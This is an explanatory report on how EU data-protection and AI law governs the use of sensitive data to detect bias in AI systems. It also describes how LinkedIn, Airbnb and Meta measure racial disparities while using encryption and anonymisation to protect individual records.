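In November 2025, a leak revealed a draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* (2025), the draft would have limited special category data to information that "directly reveals" a protected characteristic. That definition would still have covered someone's statement that they are Muslim, but no longer a pattern of visits to a health clinic. The change would have reversed the core of all three CJEU rulings.

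Digital Watch reports that the Commission dropped the new definition of sensitive data before publishing the *Digital Omnibus* (2025) on 19 November, but kept most of the other changes.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, does not appear to have brought it back. In *Assessment of the first draft*, the digital rights network EDRi lists only two changes to Article 9 in a Council compromise from March 2026, one on sensitive data that end up in AI systems and one on biometric identity checks. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and its account of the deal centres on cookies, pseudonymised data and AI training.

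The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy. The campaign group noyb graded the amendments, and its *Ranking* (2026) says that some from the centre-right European People's Party would limit the scope of privacy protection. Until the negotiations end, the narrower definition could return.

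Supporters of a narrower rule can use Szpunar's argument that if almost any record might hint at something sensitive, even careful companies can never be sure that they comply. Fiorentini expects some to stop using data they could lawfully have used. Audits are an obvious use to drop, since few organisations have a commercial reason to run them. Business groups want more simplification than they are getting. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus has moved in entirely the wrong direction.

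Opponents point out that companies now learn most sensitive things about people through profiling. Under the leaked draft, a woman who had told a platform her religion would have had more protection than one who had kept it private and whose religion the platform had guessed. A wrong guess can also do as much damage as a correct one, since an employer who rejects an applicant for having a Muslim-sounding name harms her whatever she believes. The narrower rule would have removed an obstacle for auditors, but also for the supplier that let recruiters filter candidates by inferred ethnicity. That supplier would still have had to comply with equality law and the GDPR's general rules on fairness. The draft might not have removed the obstacle for either of them, because once software has written "Black" in a column beside someone's name, a court might well find that the column directly reveals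 her ethnic origin.

Other parts of the Omnibus could affect audits more. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. The GDPR might then not have applied to an outside auditor who received coded records without the key. The CJEU had already accepted in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but EDRi argues that the ruling depended on very specific facts. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has kept the existing definition of personal data.

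The March compromise also let organisations refuse an access request if they can demonstrate an "abusive intention". An applicant who suspects discrimination may well ask for her inferred ethnicity to use it against the company, and EDRi wants the law to state that exploratory requests are not abusive. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. According to a trade union study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Omnibus would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. A separate change would excuse an organisation from informing people when it reuses their data for its own research, if it applies the GDPR's research safeguards. A bank running a genuine study of its loan decisions might then estimate applicants' ethnicity without telling each of them, though it would still need an Article 9 exception.

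## The European Union's exception for detecting bias in AI systems

Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets organisations that develop or use AI process special category data to find and correct bias, despite the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and replaced a narrower exception, Article 10(5), which never took effect.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

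The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already contained an exception, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which are mainly those used in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Only providers could use it, meaning organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The draft required "appropriate" safeguards, and van Bekkum asked, in slides for a CNIL (2023) event, who would decide what was appropriate. In May 2023 the European Parliament proposed more detailed safeguards, including a ban on passing the data to third parties and a duty to document why the provider needed the data. The Act adopted in 2024 included these safeguards among the six conditions of Article 10(5).

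The exception in Article 10(5) did not cover deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system could not test it using ethnicity data, although the supplier could have. The exception also did not cover companies whose systems were not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that these companies could only give up testing on sensitive characteristics or argue that their own system was high-risk. Breeze, the Dutch dating app, was in this position.

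In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening the exception, in a bill separate from the GDPR amendments that are still under negotiation. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the bill on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the contents of Article 10(5) to Article 4a(1). A new Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that companies may also use the exception to test recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage.

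### Permission now, obligations later

Article 10(2) of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing datasets for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The Omnibus postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the new requirements unless their providers substantially modify them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

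The delay does not affect Article 4a, which the European Union made available early so that providers could prepare for their later duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* lists the article as applicable from 2 February 2025, the start date of the chapter that contains it. But a company would be unwise to cite Article 4a as a defence for tests it ran before July 2026, because EU law rarely gives new rules retroactive effect. The Omnibus deleted Article 10(5) six days before it would have begun to apply on 2 August 2026.

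The bank that bought its scoring system may now check it for ethnic bias, but Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to do so. Equality law still forbids the bank to discriminate, whether or not it has tested the system.

### The six conditions

Suppose the invented lender has bought an AI credit-scoring system and wants to know whether it gives Black applicants lower scores. Article 4a allows the lender to process ethnicity data only as far as is "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that EU courts treat a measure as necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim. The lender must also be looking for bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must also meet all six conditions.

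The lender must first establish that other data, including synthetic and anonymised data, would not be enough. District totals would be enough if the system decided by district alone, but probably not if it also used income and occupation. Public statistics may also be unsuitable. Van Bekkum describes a check of the Dutch education agency's system for detecting student-grant fraud, where official figures on ethnicity by postcode were probably no use because they describe all residents, not just the students who received grants. Synthetic data, which consists of invented records that imitate real ones, can reproduce a link between ethnicity and credit scores only if someone has already measured that link, which is what the lender is trying to do.

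Next, the lender must put technical limits on re-use and protect the data with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. It could store each answer under a code, on a system that lets staff extract only totals. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives an example of the misuse these measures should prevent, in which a company collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and later uses them for advertising. That would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR.

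Under the third condition, only authorised staff bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the lender must document their access. It would be sensible to exclude staff who decide on loans. The fourth condition bars the lender from transferring the data to other parties or giving them access.

The lender must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This makes regular monitoring difficult. If the lender corrects a gap in March, deletes the data and switches to a new version of the system in September, it has to collect ethnicity data again to find out whether the gap has returned. It can keep the totals from the first test if they don't identify anyone.

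Finally, the lender must explain in its GDPR records why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked. The data protection authority can ask to see this explanation, but the lender does not need the authority's approval in advance.

A lender that meets the six conditions has overcome only the Article 9 prohibition. It still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must tell applicants what it is doing. Article 4a(2) doesn't require testing, so a private company can't use it to claim that it is fulfilling a legal obligation, and will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests. The exception also doesn't oblige anyone to disclose their ethnicity. Van Bekkum considers it unclear whether companies will be able to collect the data, and lists inference among the alternatives to asking.

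### Whether the lender must try inference first

If estimates of ethnicity count as "other data" under the first condition, a company has to try them before it asks people for their ethnicity. If the estimates are special category data, the company needs the exception even to make them.

After the CJEU's rulings on inferred data, estimates of a person's ethnicity almost certainly count as special category data. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, reached the same conclusion about ethnicity inferred to test for bias, however inaccurate the method. She argues that names and addresses may also become sensitive once someone uses them for this purpose. Totals that a company can compare without estimating anyone's ethnicity are more likely to count as "other data". On this view, the exception can cover both asking people their ethnicity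 and inferring it, but the company must justify the method it chooses.

Papageorgiou proposes comparing the two methods on intrusiveness, effectiveness and reasonableness. Her analysis concerns Article 10(5), but Article 4a uses the same standard of strict necessity.

Inference is more intrusive in some ways, because it uses more information about each person and people have no say in the ethnicity a company assigns them. But a thief who steals a file of names still has to work out who belongs to which group, whereas a file of recorded ethnicities shows this directly. Papageorgiou suggests giving more weight to the risk of discrimination than to the loss of control, since preventing discrimination is a main purpose of the Article 9 ban. That favours inference, but the advantage is greatest before the company makes its estimates. Once it has stored "0.73 Black" beside a name, a thief can use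 the estimate almost as easily as a recorded answer. The company could reduce this risk by keeping names and estimates in separate files, or by deleting each estimate after adding it to a total.

Asking people their race is generally more effective than inferring it. A company has to prefer a less intrusive method only if it works about as well, and using inferred race can lead to large errors in the measured gap between groups, probably more so in Europe than in the United States. Inference may work better where the bias depends on how others see a person.

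A company also doesn't have to choose an unreasonable alternative. Papageorgiou considers whether it is reasonable to make companies that already hold names collect ethnicity data from scratch. Inferring ethnicity from names is usually cheaper, but that alone doesn't make it effective. She would also exclude unethical methods, such as guessing sexual orientation from faces. She leaves open whether "strictly" necessary means that bias testing must be impossible without sensitive data, or only that the company must examine the alternatives more rigorously.

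She gives no general answer, since the comparison depends on the case. But an employer that could easily add an optional question about ethnicity to its application form would struggle to show that it strictly needed to infer ethnicity from names. A company with records of past decisions but no practical way to contact those people would have a better argument, especially if it had checked its method against some self-reported data.

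Breeze could make a stronger argument for inference than most companies. Its problem concerned dark-skinned users, and users can refuse to answer a question about skin colour. Article 4a does not depend on consent, so Breeze might be able to have staff label skin colour in a sample of profile photographs and compare how often its app shows each group. It would have to explain why a survey was not enough and meet the article's other conditions. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer individuals' race from biometric data, but the prohibition does not cover labelling lawfully acquired sets of images. If Breeze used software, it would have to show that it was doing only that kind of labelling.

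### External auditors

The ban on access by other parties is a serious obstacle to independent audits. Read literally, it prevents the lender from giving an auditing firm a file that contains applicants' ethnicity, even under a strict contract. It would also stop the auditor from opening the file on the lender's premises, because it covers data "otherwise accessed" by others.

"Other parties" could arguably be read more narrowly, as meaning only third parties in the GDPR's sense. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, which handle data on an organisation's behalf and under its instructions, as a cloud storage company might. On this reading, the lender could hire an auditing firm as its processor. But the AI Act does not use the GDPR's term, and the words "otherwise accessed" suggest a broad ban. A processor also has to follow its client's instructions, which is awkward for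 an auditor who is supposed to be independent.

The safest arrangement is to run the test where the data is already held. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes recital 69 of the AI Act, which encourages technology that "permits algorithms to be brought to the data". The auditor could write the code and the lender could run it on its own system, sharing only the totals. The auditor would have to trust that the lender ran the code on the complete file and had recorded ethnicity honestly. She could plant test records or have the lender's system log every step, but she could not inspect the ethnicity data herself.

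The exception also does not help outsiders who want to collect the data independently. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the draft did not allow data brokers to collect sensitive data on behalf of others and sell it to providers. An equality charity that surveyed a bank's applicants would face the same problem under Article 4a, because it neither provides nor deploys the bank's system.

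Public authorities have other ways to obtain data or documentation. Data protection authorities can inspect personal data under the GDPR. Under the Omnibus, bodies that enforce equality law can ask the authorities supervising AI systems for documentation that the AI Act requires, which may not include individual ethnicity records. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, may appoint independent auditors, but Article 4a does not specify whether these auditors may see data that a company collected under it.

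### Decisions without AI, and academic studies

Article 4a applies only to AI systems and models. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Van Bekkum explains that this definition clearly covers machine learning but in principle seems to exclude simple software, and that borderline cases depend on context. If a lender's staff wrote a rule that approves applications from Northside more often than those from Southside, the lender may therefore be unable to use the exception to test it, although it could test a machine-learning model that had found the same pattern. This gap particularly affects governments because they mainly use rule-based systems.

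The exception does not cover decisions made entirely by people. If loan officers decide without AI, Article 4a gives the bank no basis for recording applicants' ethnicity, even though district totals are least reliable for such decisions. But if the bank used the officers' past decisions to train a scoring system, it could examine the training data for bias and might find the officers' discrimination that way.

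Van Bekkum reads Article 10(5) as allowing providers of high-risk systems to look for bias only in the datasets they use for development, not in the model or in how customers use it. Article 4a(1) keeps the wording that reading is based on, while Article 4a(2) does not mention datasets. A bank that deploys a high-risk system may therefore have more freedom to test real decisions than the company that built it. The difference may be small in practice, because a provider can run its model on a test dataset and compare the results across groups.

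Other audits have to rely on the GDPR's older exceptions. Van Bekkum knows of no national law in Europe that provides an exception for removing bias from AI systems, and a bank that wants to test its human decisions can usually rely only on consent. The British equality-monitoring condition, by contrast, covers both human and software decisions.

Article 4a makes it easier for companies to test their own AI systems but does little for academics, who can sometimes rely on national research exemptions instead. A university that studies a bank's AI system does not provide or deploy it, and the AI Act generally excludes systems developed solely for scientific research. The fourth condition also bars the bank from giving the university ethnicity data it collected under the exception. *Fairness versus privacy* argues that researchers need secure and lawful access to real sensitive data even to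 develop less intrusive methods, because without it they can study only hypothetical cases.

### Arguments for and against

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius write in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that, besides making tests possible, an exception could increase consumers' trust in AI.

Their main arguments against an exception concern privacy and abuse. People can feel uneasy about having their ethnicity or religion stored even if nobody misuses the data, and hackers may steal it. Some companies might collect large amounts of sensitive data and claim that they need it for audits. The techniques for removing bias are also immature, so a company could take these risks and still not produce a fair system. The two researchers kept changing their minds while writing the paper on which the article is based, and concluded that how to strike the balance was a political decision.

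*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that letting AI providers interpret the conditions themselves invites inconsistent and self-serving decisions. A provider that wanted sensitive data could describe almost any test as necessary. Heavy fines may deter this, but they may also deter careful companies from testing.

The EU's data protection authorities accepted the need for an exception. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, acknowledged that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in a test, but that undetected bias may harm more people once the system is in use. They in principle supported extending the exception to other AI systems, because no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one. They objected to several details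 of the Commission's proposal, which would have replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

| Request in the joint opinion | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary" for everyone | Accepted |
| Limit the exception for lower-risk systems to sufficiently serious harm | Partly accepted: the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination |
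| Give examples of lower-risk systems that would justify it | One example, public permits and licences |
| Make clear whether companies have a duty to test | Accepted: Article 4a(2) creates none |
| Recognise data protection authorities as the main supervisors | Not stated in Article 4a, but the GDPR, which they enforce, still applies |

The final text addresses much of the worry about abuse, because a company that keeps the data after the test, uses it for marketing or sells it breaks the conditions. In *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum considered the 2024 text considerably better than the Commission's first draft because it was narrower and had more safeguards. Article 4a keeps those safeguards but applies them to far more companies, so regulators have more to supervise.

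Article 4a does not resolve the objection that companies judge for themselves whether a test is strictly necessary. A regulator may never read a company's explanation. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had suggested a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which data protection authorities could check how companies store and use the data. The AI Act provides for sandboxes, but companies can rely on Article 4a without using one. The EDPB and the Commission planned to publish joint guidelines in 2026 on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which could at least make companies' judgments more consistent.

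The exception does not ensure that companies will look for bias or correct what they find. It allows processing that is strictly necessary for "bias detection and correction", so a company that wanted to measure bias without acting on it would have difficulty justifying its use of the data. A company can also avoid finding bias by not testing for it, unless it provides a high-risk system and the duty in Article 10(2) has begun to apply.

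## Measuring disparities while hiding individual records

If an auditor puts people's names, race and outcomes in one file, a hacker could steal it, or a manager could later use it to select people by race, as customers of one British recruitment supplier could. LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta have each built a system that measures racial disparities in the United States without keeping such a file. LinkedIn has published the fullest account of the three.

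### What LinkedIn knows about its members

LinkedIn wants to know whether its AI systems, such as those that rank members or recommend jobs, work equally well for people of different races. About 6% of its US members have reported their race and ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Osoba and colleagues estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior jobs. An earlier LinkedIn analysis that used only survey answers gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between white and Black members is similar in both analyses, but unless they defined seniority differently, people who answered the survey are much more likely to hold senior jobs than other members.

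LinkedIn tried adjusting the survey results statistically to account for who had answered. The adjusted results showed the right direction of bias but did not reliably show its size, and every AI system would have needed its own adjustment. LinkedIn also considered estimating race from the affiliations that members express on the site. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* explains that LinkedIn rejected this idea because it did not want to assign anyone a race. Instead, it combines the survey answers with BISG probabilities, which it calculates anew for each test and then deletes, and members can opt out.

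### Deliberate errors in the survey answers

Before each test, LinkedIn changes some of the survey answers at random. This technique, called randomised response, dates from 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed it as a way to get honest answers to sensitive survey questions. If some answers are false, nobody who sees a record can be certain what that person said. The probability of keeping a true answer is

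P(keep) = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

Here k is the number of categories, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. LinkedIn uses six categories (k = 6) and sets ε to 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, it keeps 90 ÷ (90 + 5), or 94.7%, of the answers and changes the other 5.3%, with an equal chance of each wrong category. A lower ε protects people better but makes the data less accurate. If ε were 1, LinkedIn would keep only 35% of the answers.

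The formula is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a result. At 4.5 the limit is loose. A member who answered "Black" is 90 times as likely to have a record that says "Black" as a member who gave another answer. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this would be weak protection by itself, and use it mainly to stop people from working out survey answers by comparing repeated tests. LinkedIn refuses to store altered answers, which suggests that it draws new errors for each test. If so, someone who saw many versions of one person's record could still pick out the most frequent answer, and other controls have to prevent that.

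The errors matter most for small groups. Suppose 10,000 members answer the survey and 100 of them are Native American. Randomised response keeps about 95 of those 100 answers, but it also changes about 104 of the other 9,900 to "Native American", so more than half of the records with that label are wrong. LinkedIn could correct the total because it knows the error rate. Here, 1.99% of records are labelled "Native American". Subtracting the 1.05% expected by chance and dividing by 0.937 gives the correct 1%. The divisor is the probability that a Native American member gets that label minus the probability that any other member does. In 2024 the researchers listed a correction of this kind as future work.

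Survey answers would also stand out from BISG estimates because they give one group a probability of 100%. LinkedIn therefore reduces any probability above 82.5% to just under that cut-off and spreads the difference across the other groups. About a tenth of members have a BISG estimate above the cut-off, so the survey records are hidden among theirs. But a member who told LinkedIn that she is Black then has a weight of only about 0.82 in the Black average, and the remaining weight goes to groups she doesn't belong to.

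### Two teams and their keys

Two LinkedIn teams carry out the test. The testing team, which works on responsible AI, has members' identifiers and race probabilities. The product team runs the AI system and has identifiers and outcomes, such as whether the system wrongly flagged a member. The teams combine their data in six steps:

1. The testing team encrypts the identifiers with one key and the race probabilities with another, sends both to the product team and deletes its unencrypted copy.
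2. The product team encrypts those identifiers again with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team encrypts its own list of identifiers and outcomes and sends it to the testing team.
4. The testing team adds its encryption to the identifiers on that list. Both lists now have both layers of encryption, so the testing team can match the rows, after which it deletes the identifiers.
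5. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have identifiers attached, and uses them to calculate totals from the outcomes, which remain encrypted.
6. The product team decrypts the totals and works out a rate for each group.

The matching works because the order of encryption doesn't matter. As a toy example, suppose each team encrypts an identifier by raising it to a secret power. If the identifier is 3 and the powers are 2 and 5, one order gives 3² = 9 and then 9⁵ = 59,049. The other gives 3⁵ = 243 and then 243² = 59,049. Each team can therefore recognise a match without knowing the other's key. The real system uses enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that is impractical to reverse.

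The fifth step uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add up numbers without reading them. In another toy example, suppose the product team encrypts a value by making it a power of 2, so that 3 becomes 2³ and 4 becomes 2⁴. Multiplying these gives 2⁷, the encrypted form of 3 + 4. Raising 2³ to the power of 5 gives 2¹⁵, the encrypted form of 3 × 5. The testing team can therefore multiply each hidden outcome by a race probability and add up the results. LinkedIn uses a much stronger scheme, Paillier encryption, which also adds randomness so that equal values look different once encrypted.

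Suppose a test covers three members, whose probabilities of being Black are 0.73, 0.40 and 0.10, and the AI system made a mistake about the first and third. The weighted total of mistakes is 0.73 + 0.10, or 0.83, and the weighted number of Black members is 1.23. The estimated error rate for Black members is 0.83 ÷ 1.23, or 67%. The encryption does not allow division, so the testing team multiplies both totals by the same random number and sends them separately to the product team, which does the division. The random number hides the totals from the product team but cancels out when it divides them.

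To measure uncertainty, the testing team repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the matched rows. Encryption slows the work even without resampling, but not impractically so. In LinkedIn's 2024 tests, matching two lists of 20 million members took less than an hour on a modest share of its computing cluster. Osoba and colleagues found that the main burden was checking the software, which took at least ten times as much effort as for a system run by one team.

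### What the two teams could still learn

The protection depends on the two teams, which work for the same company, keeping their keys separate. The testing team also sees unencrypted race probabilities during the fifth step. BISG always gives the same probabilities for the same surname and postcode, so someone who recalculated them could probably recognise some of the rows and learn who was in the test, but not the outcomes. In 2024 LinkedIn also planned to keep the probabilities encrypted throughout, but the 2026 system still decrypts them.

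The product team could try to learn one member's race by running a test with and without that member and comparing the results. LinkedIn therefore requires approval for new tests, sets a minimum number of members, and forbids repeating a test with only a few records changed.

### Low measured bias, and how much that means

Osoba and colleagues report tests of two AI systems in use, one of which ranks members. For that system, the researchers compared neighbours in the ranking to see whether the lower-ranked person later turned out to be the better match. If the lower-ranked person was regularly the better match when they were Black, Hispanic or Native American, the system would be ranking those members too low. The researchers found no significant sign of this in the top six places. However, they had combined the three groups because testing each pair of groups separately would have needed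 far more data, so an error that harmed Black members could have been hidden in the combined result by one that favoured Hispanic members.

The other system recommends jobs. The researchers compared the quality of its recommendations for members of six racial and ethnic groups and found no significant differences. However, the quality for every group was below 80% of the quality measured on the system's full test data. This is probably because the comparison left out members abroad, since BISG works only for the United States, and residents of some US states, because of local privacy laws. The comparison is still valid for the members it covered, but it may not hold for the others.

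These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may seem. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the confidence intervals for different groups do not overlap. For two independent groups measured with equal precision, that requires a gap of about 3.9 times each group's standard error, while the usual test requires 2.8. A strict rule is partly justified when there are 15 pairs of groups to compare, since a few will differ by chance, but it makes a real gap easier to miss. Members whose race is hard to infer from their names and addresses count almost equally towards every group, which can also shrink the measured gaps.

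The researchers tested the encrypted arithmetic on invented data for 40,000 searches, with known differences between neighbours in the ranking. The results were within 0.0003 of the true values, so encryption did not distort the calculation. This test could not establish whether the race estimates were good enough, because the researchers had made race unrelated to outcomes in the invented data, which removes the main cause of error in the weighted estimator. They checked BISG separately against the survey answers, their only benchmark, although respondents had chosen to answer. Adding first names made no meaningful difference. Removing addresses helped slightly overall but made the estimates worse for small groups.

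### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb began Project Lighthouse in 2020, after Black travellers had described hosts rejecting them because of their race. The project measures perceived race, the race others would assume a guest to be, because hosts who discriminate act on that assumption. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains that Airbnb's early research had found BISG too inaccurate to measure the gap in acceptance rates precisely. Airbnb also decided not to use software that classifies faces until outside groups had examined it more closely. Instead, people at an outside company look at each guest's first name and profile photograph and record the race they perceive.

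Airbnb first makes its booking records harder to trace to a guest. If only one guest had one acceptance and two rejections, an employee could find that person in the company's other files. Airbnb therefore groups similar guests and gives everyone in a group the same figures. A guest with one rejection and a guest with two might both be recorded as having 1.5. Airbnb removes guests who are too unusual to group, such as one with eleven acceptances when nobody else has more than two. The result is called k-anonymity, because at least k people share each set of figures.

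Each row then gets a random number in place of the guest's identity. Airbnb encrypts the names and photographs so that only the outside company can decrypt them, which prevents Airbnb from using them to trace the random numbers back to guests. The outside company returns a perceived race for each number. If everyone in a group has the same perceived race, knowing that a guest is in the group would reveal that guest's label, so Airbnb changes one label at random. Airbnb deletes the finished data after 30 days. Guests can opt out, according to HKS Spotlight, a set of Harvard Kennedy School case studies.

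This process doesn't completely hide race. If four of the five people in a group are labelled Black, each of them is probably Black, and Basu and colleagues aimed only to keep anyone from being certain. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (2022) adds that repeating the process with different booking data could identify someone's race. For example, if a guest's group included only people labelled Black or white in one dataset and only people labelled Black or Asian in another, someone who knew both groups could conclude that the guest was labelled Black, unless Airbnb had changed one of the labels.

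Grouping guests also makes disparities harder to detect. In Airbnb's simulations, it increased the smallest change a test could reliably detect by up to 20%, depending on the size of the groups, so the company needs larger samples. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks analysts now run before using the data. In simulations based on US census records, anonymised data that passed the checks led to the same statistical conclusion as the original data in 95.7% of tests, compared with 74.3% for data that failed. One real analysis needed 200,000 records to pass the checks.

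Airbnb has used the system to change its service. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 to 1.4 points. Airbnb gives part of the credit to letting more guests book without a host's approval and to making pending requests more prominent for hosts. These changes could have helped everyone, and the overall failure rate did fall. The relative gap in failure rates narrowed less, as guests perceived as Black were 46% more likely than guests perceived as white to fail to book in 2021 and 37% more likely in 2023.

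Project Lighthouse still seems to be in use. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) describes it in the present tense, and Bloomston and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that they had relied on their methods for many years. Bloomston (2026) has also published the anonymisation software as *Project Lighthouse Anonymize* for other organisations to use.

### Meta's advertising system

Meta built its system because of a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Facebook's algorithm for choosing who saw housing advertisements discriminated against some users in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled the same month. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the company paid a $115,054 penalty, then the maximum under the Act, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System.

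Meta's settlement with the Department of Justice over housing advertisements requires it to reduce "variance" by sex and estimated race. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023) defines variance as the difference in demographic makeup between the users eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. If 20% of eligible users are Black but only 12% of views are by Black users, the variance is eight percentage points.

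*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Meta uses BISG to estimate race, but only for batches of people. When someone sees a housing advertisement, Meta adds their surname and postcode to a batch for that advertisement. Once the batch is large enough, a separate tool estimates its racial make-up and adds random noise to the totals. Meta keeps a running count for each advertisement and clears the batch. It then uses the counts to adjust who sees the advertisement next.

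LinkedIn and Airbnb use their results to decide whether to change a product, but Meta's system acts on its estimates automatically. Errors in the estimates can therefore affect which users see an advertisement. If an algorithm favoured white users over Black users with the same surnames and postcodes, the estimated variance could be zero, and Meta's system would not correct the disparity.

The settlement also gave outsiders some control over the system. Marketing Dive reports that Meta and the government chose the consultancy Guidehouse to review the system's compliance, with a court to settle disputes. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets, and Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reported that Meta planned to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The Justice Department said at the time that court oversight would last until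 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta can now decide whether to keep the system, although it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act.

### What encryption leaves unsolved

Encryption and prompt deletion make race data much harder to steal or re-use. Once the data is deleted, for example, a recruiter can't use it to filter candidates by ethnicity. This protects survey answers substantially, because a thief has no other easy way to get them. It protects BISG estimates less, since anyone with LinkedIn's list of names and postcodes can quickly recalculate them.

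Encryption does not correct a wrong estimate. An auditor who measures a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 20, as with the lender whose officers favour white applicants, will still measure 5 points if she encrypts the records, and nobody will be able to look through them to find out why. Encryption also makes bad data harder to notice. LinkedIn's testing team never sees the outcomes, so it cannot tell whether the product team left out some records or encrypted the wrong ones.

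Encryption also doesn't remove the need for consent where the law requires it. LinkedIn and Airbnb let people opt out, but laws like Virginia's require opt-in consent. Leaving out the residents of some states avoids the consent requirement, but then nobody checks whether the system treats those members fairly. In the EU, a company would still need an exception such as Article 4a, though a design like LinkedIn's could make that article's security conditions easier to meet. Osoba and colleagues see the lack of a common set of ethnic categories across EU countries as a more basic obstacle.

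The company usually decides what to test and what to publish. LinkedIn's staff approve the tests and chose which two to describe, and Airbnb's published figures cover booking success but not, for example, the prices guests pay. An outside auditor or regulator could hold one set of keys in the testing team's place. It could then measure disparities without seeing any named person's outcome, though it would still need a source of race data and have to trust the company to supply complete records. Of the three companies, only Meta had to meet targets negotiated with a government and enforceable in court.

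## Asking people directly, and other substitutes for inference

The systems at LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta protect race data, but they still need that data as an input, and for most users it is an estimate. An auditor can sometimes avoid estimates by asking people directly, obtaining group totals from a body that already has the data, or running tests that involve none of the organisation's real customers.

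### Voluntary surveys

A survey produces self-reported data, but only for those who answer. According to the UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), 65% of respondents to a 2022 survey would be comfortable giving the government demographic data to check whether services are fair. In separate research, 77% were not concerned about sharing it when applying for a job. People were most reluctant to give it to big technology and social media companies.

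Actual response rates vary far more. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have answered its survey, but hardly any of the pymetrics applicants chose "prefer not to say" about their gender. Much of the difference is probably because every job applicant sees the question while already filling in a form.

LinkedIn's survey suggests that the people who decline to answer are not a random group, and the UK government warned that people from groups that have experienced discrimination may be less willing to answer. A survey can therefore miss the people the audit is about.

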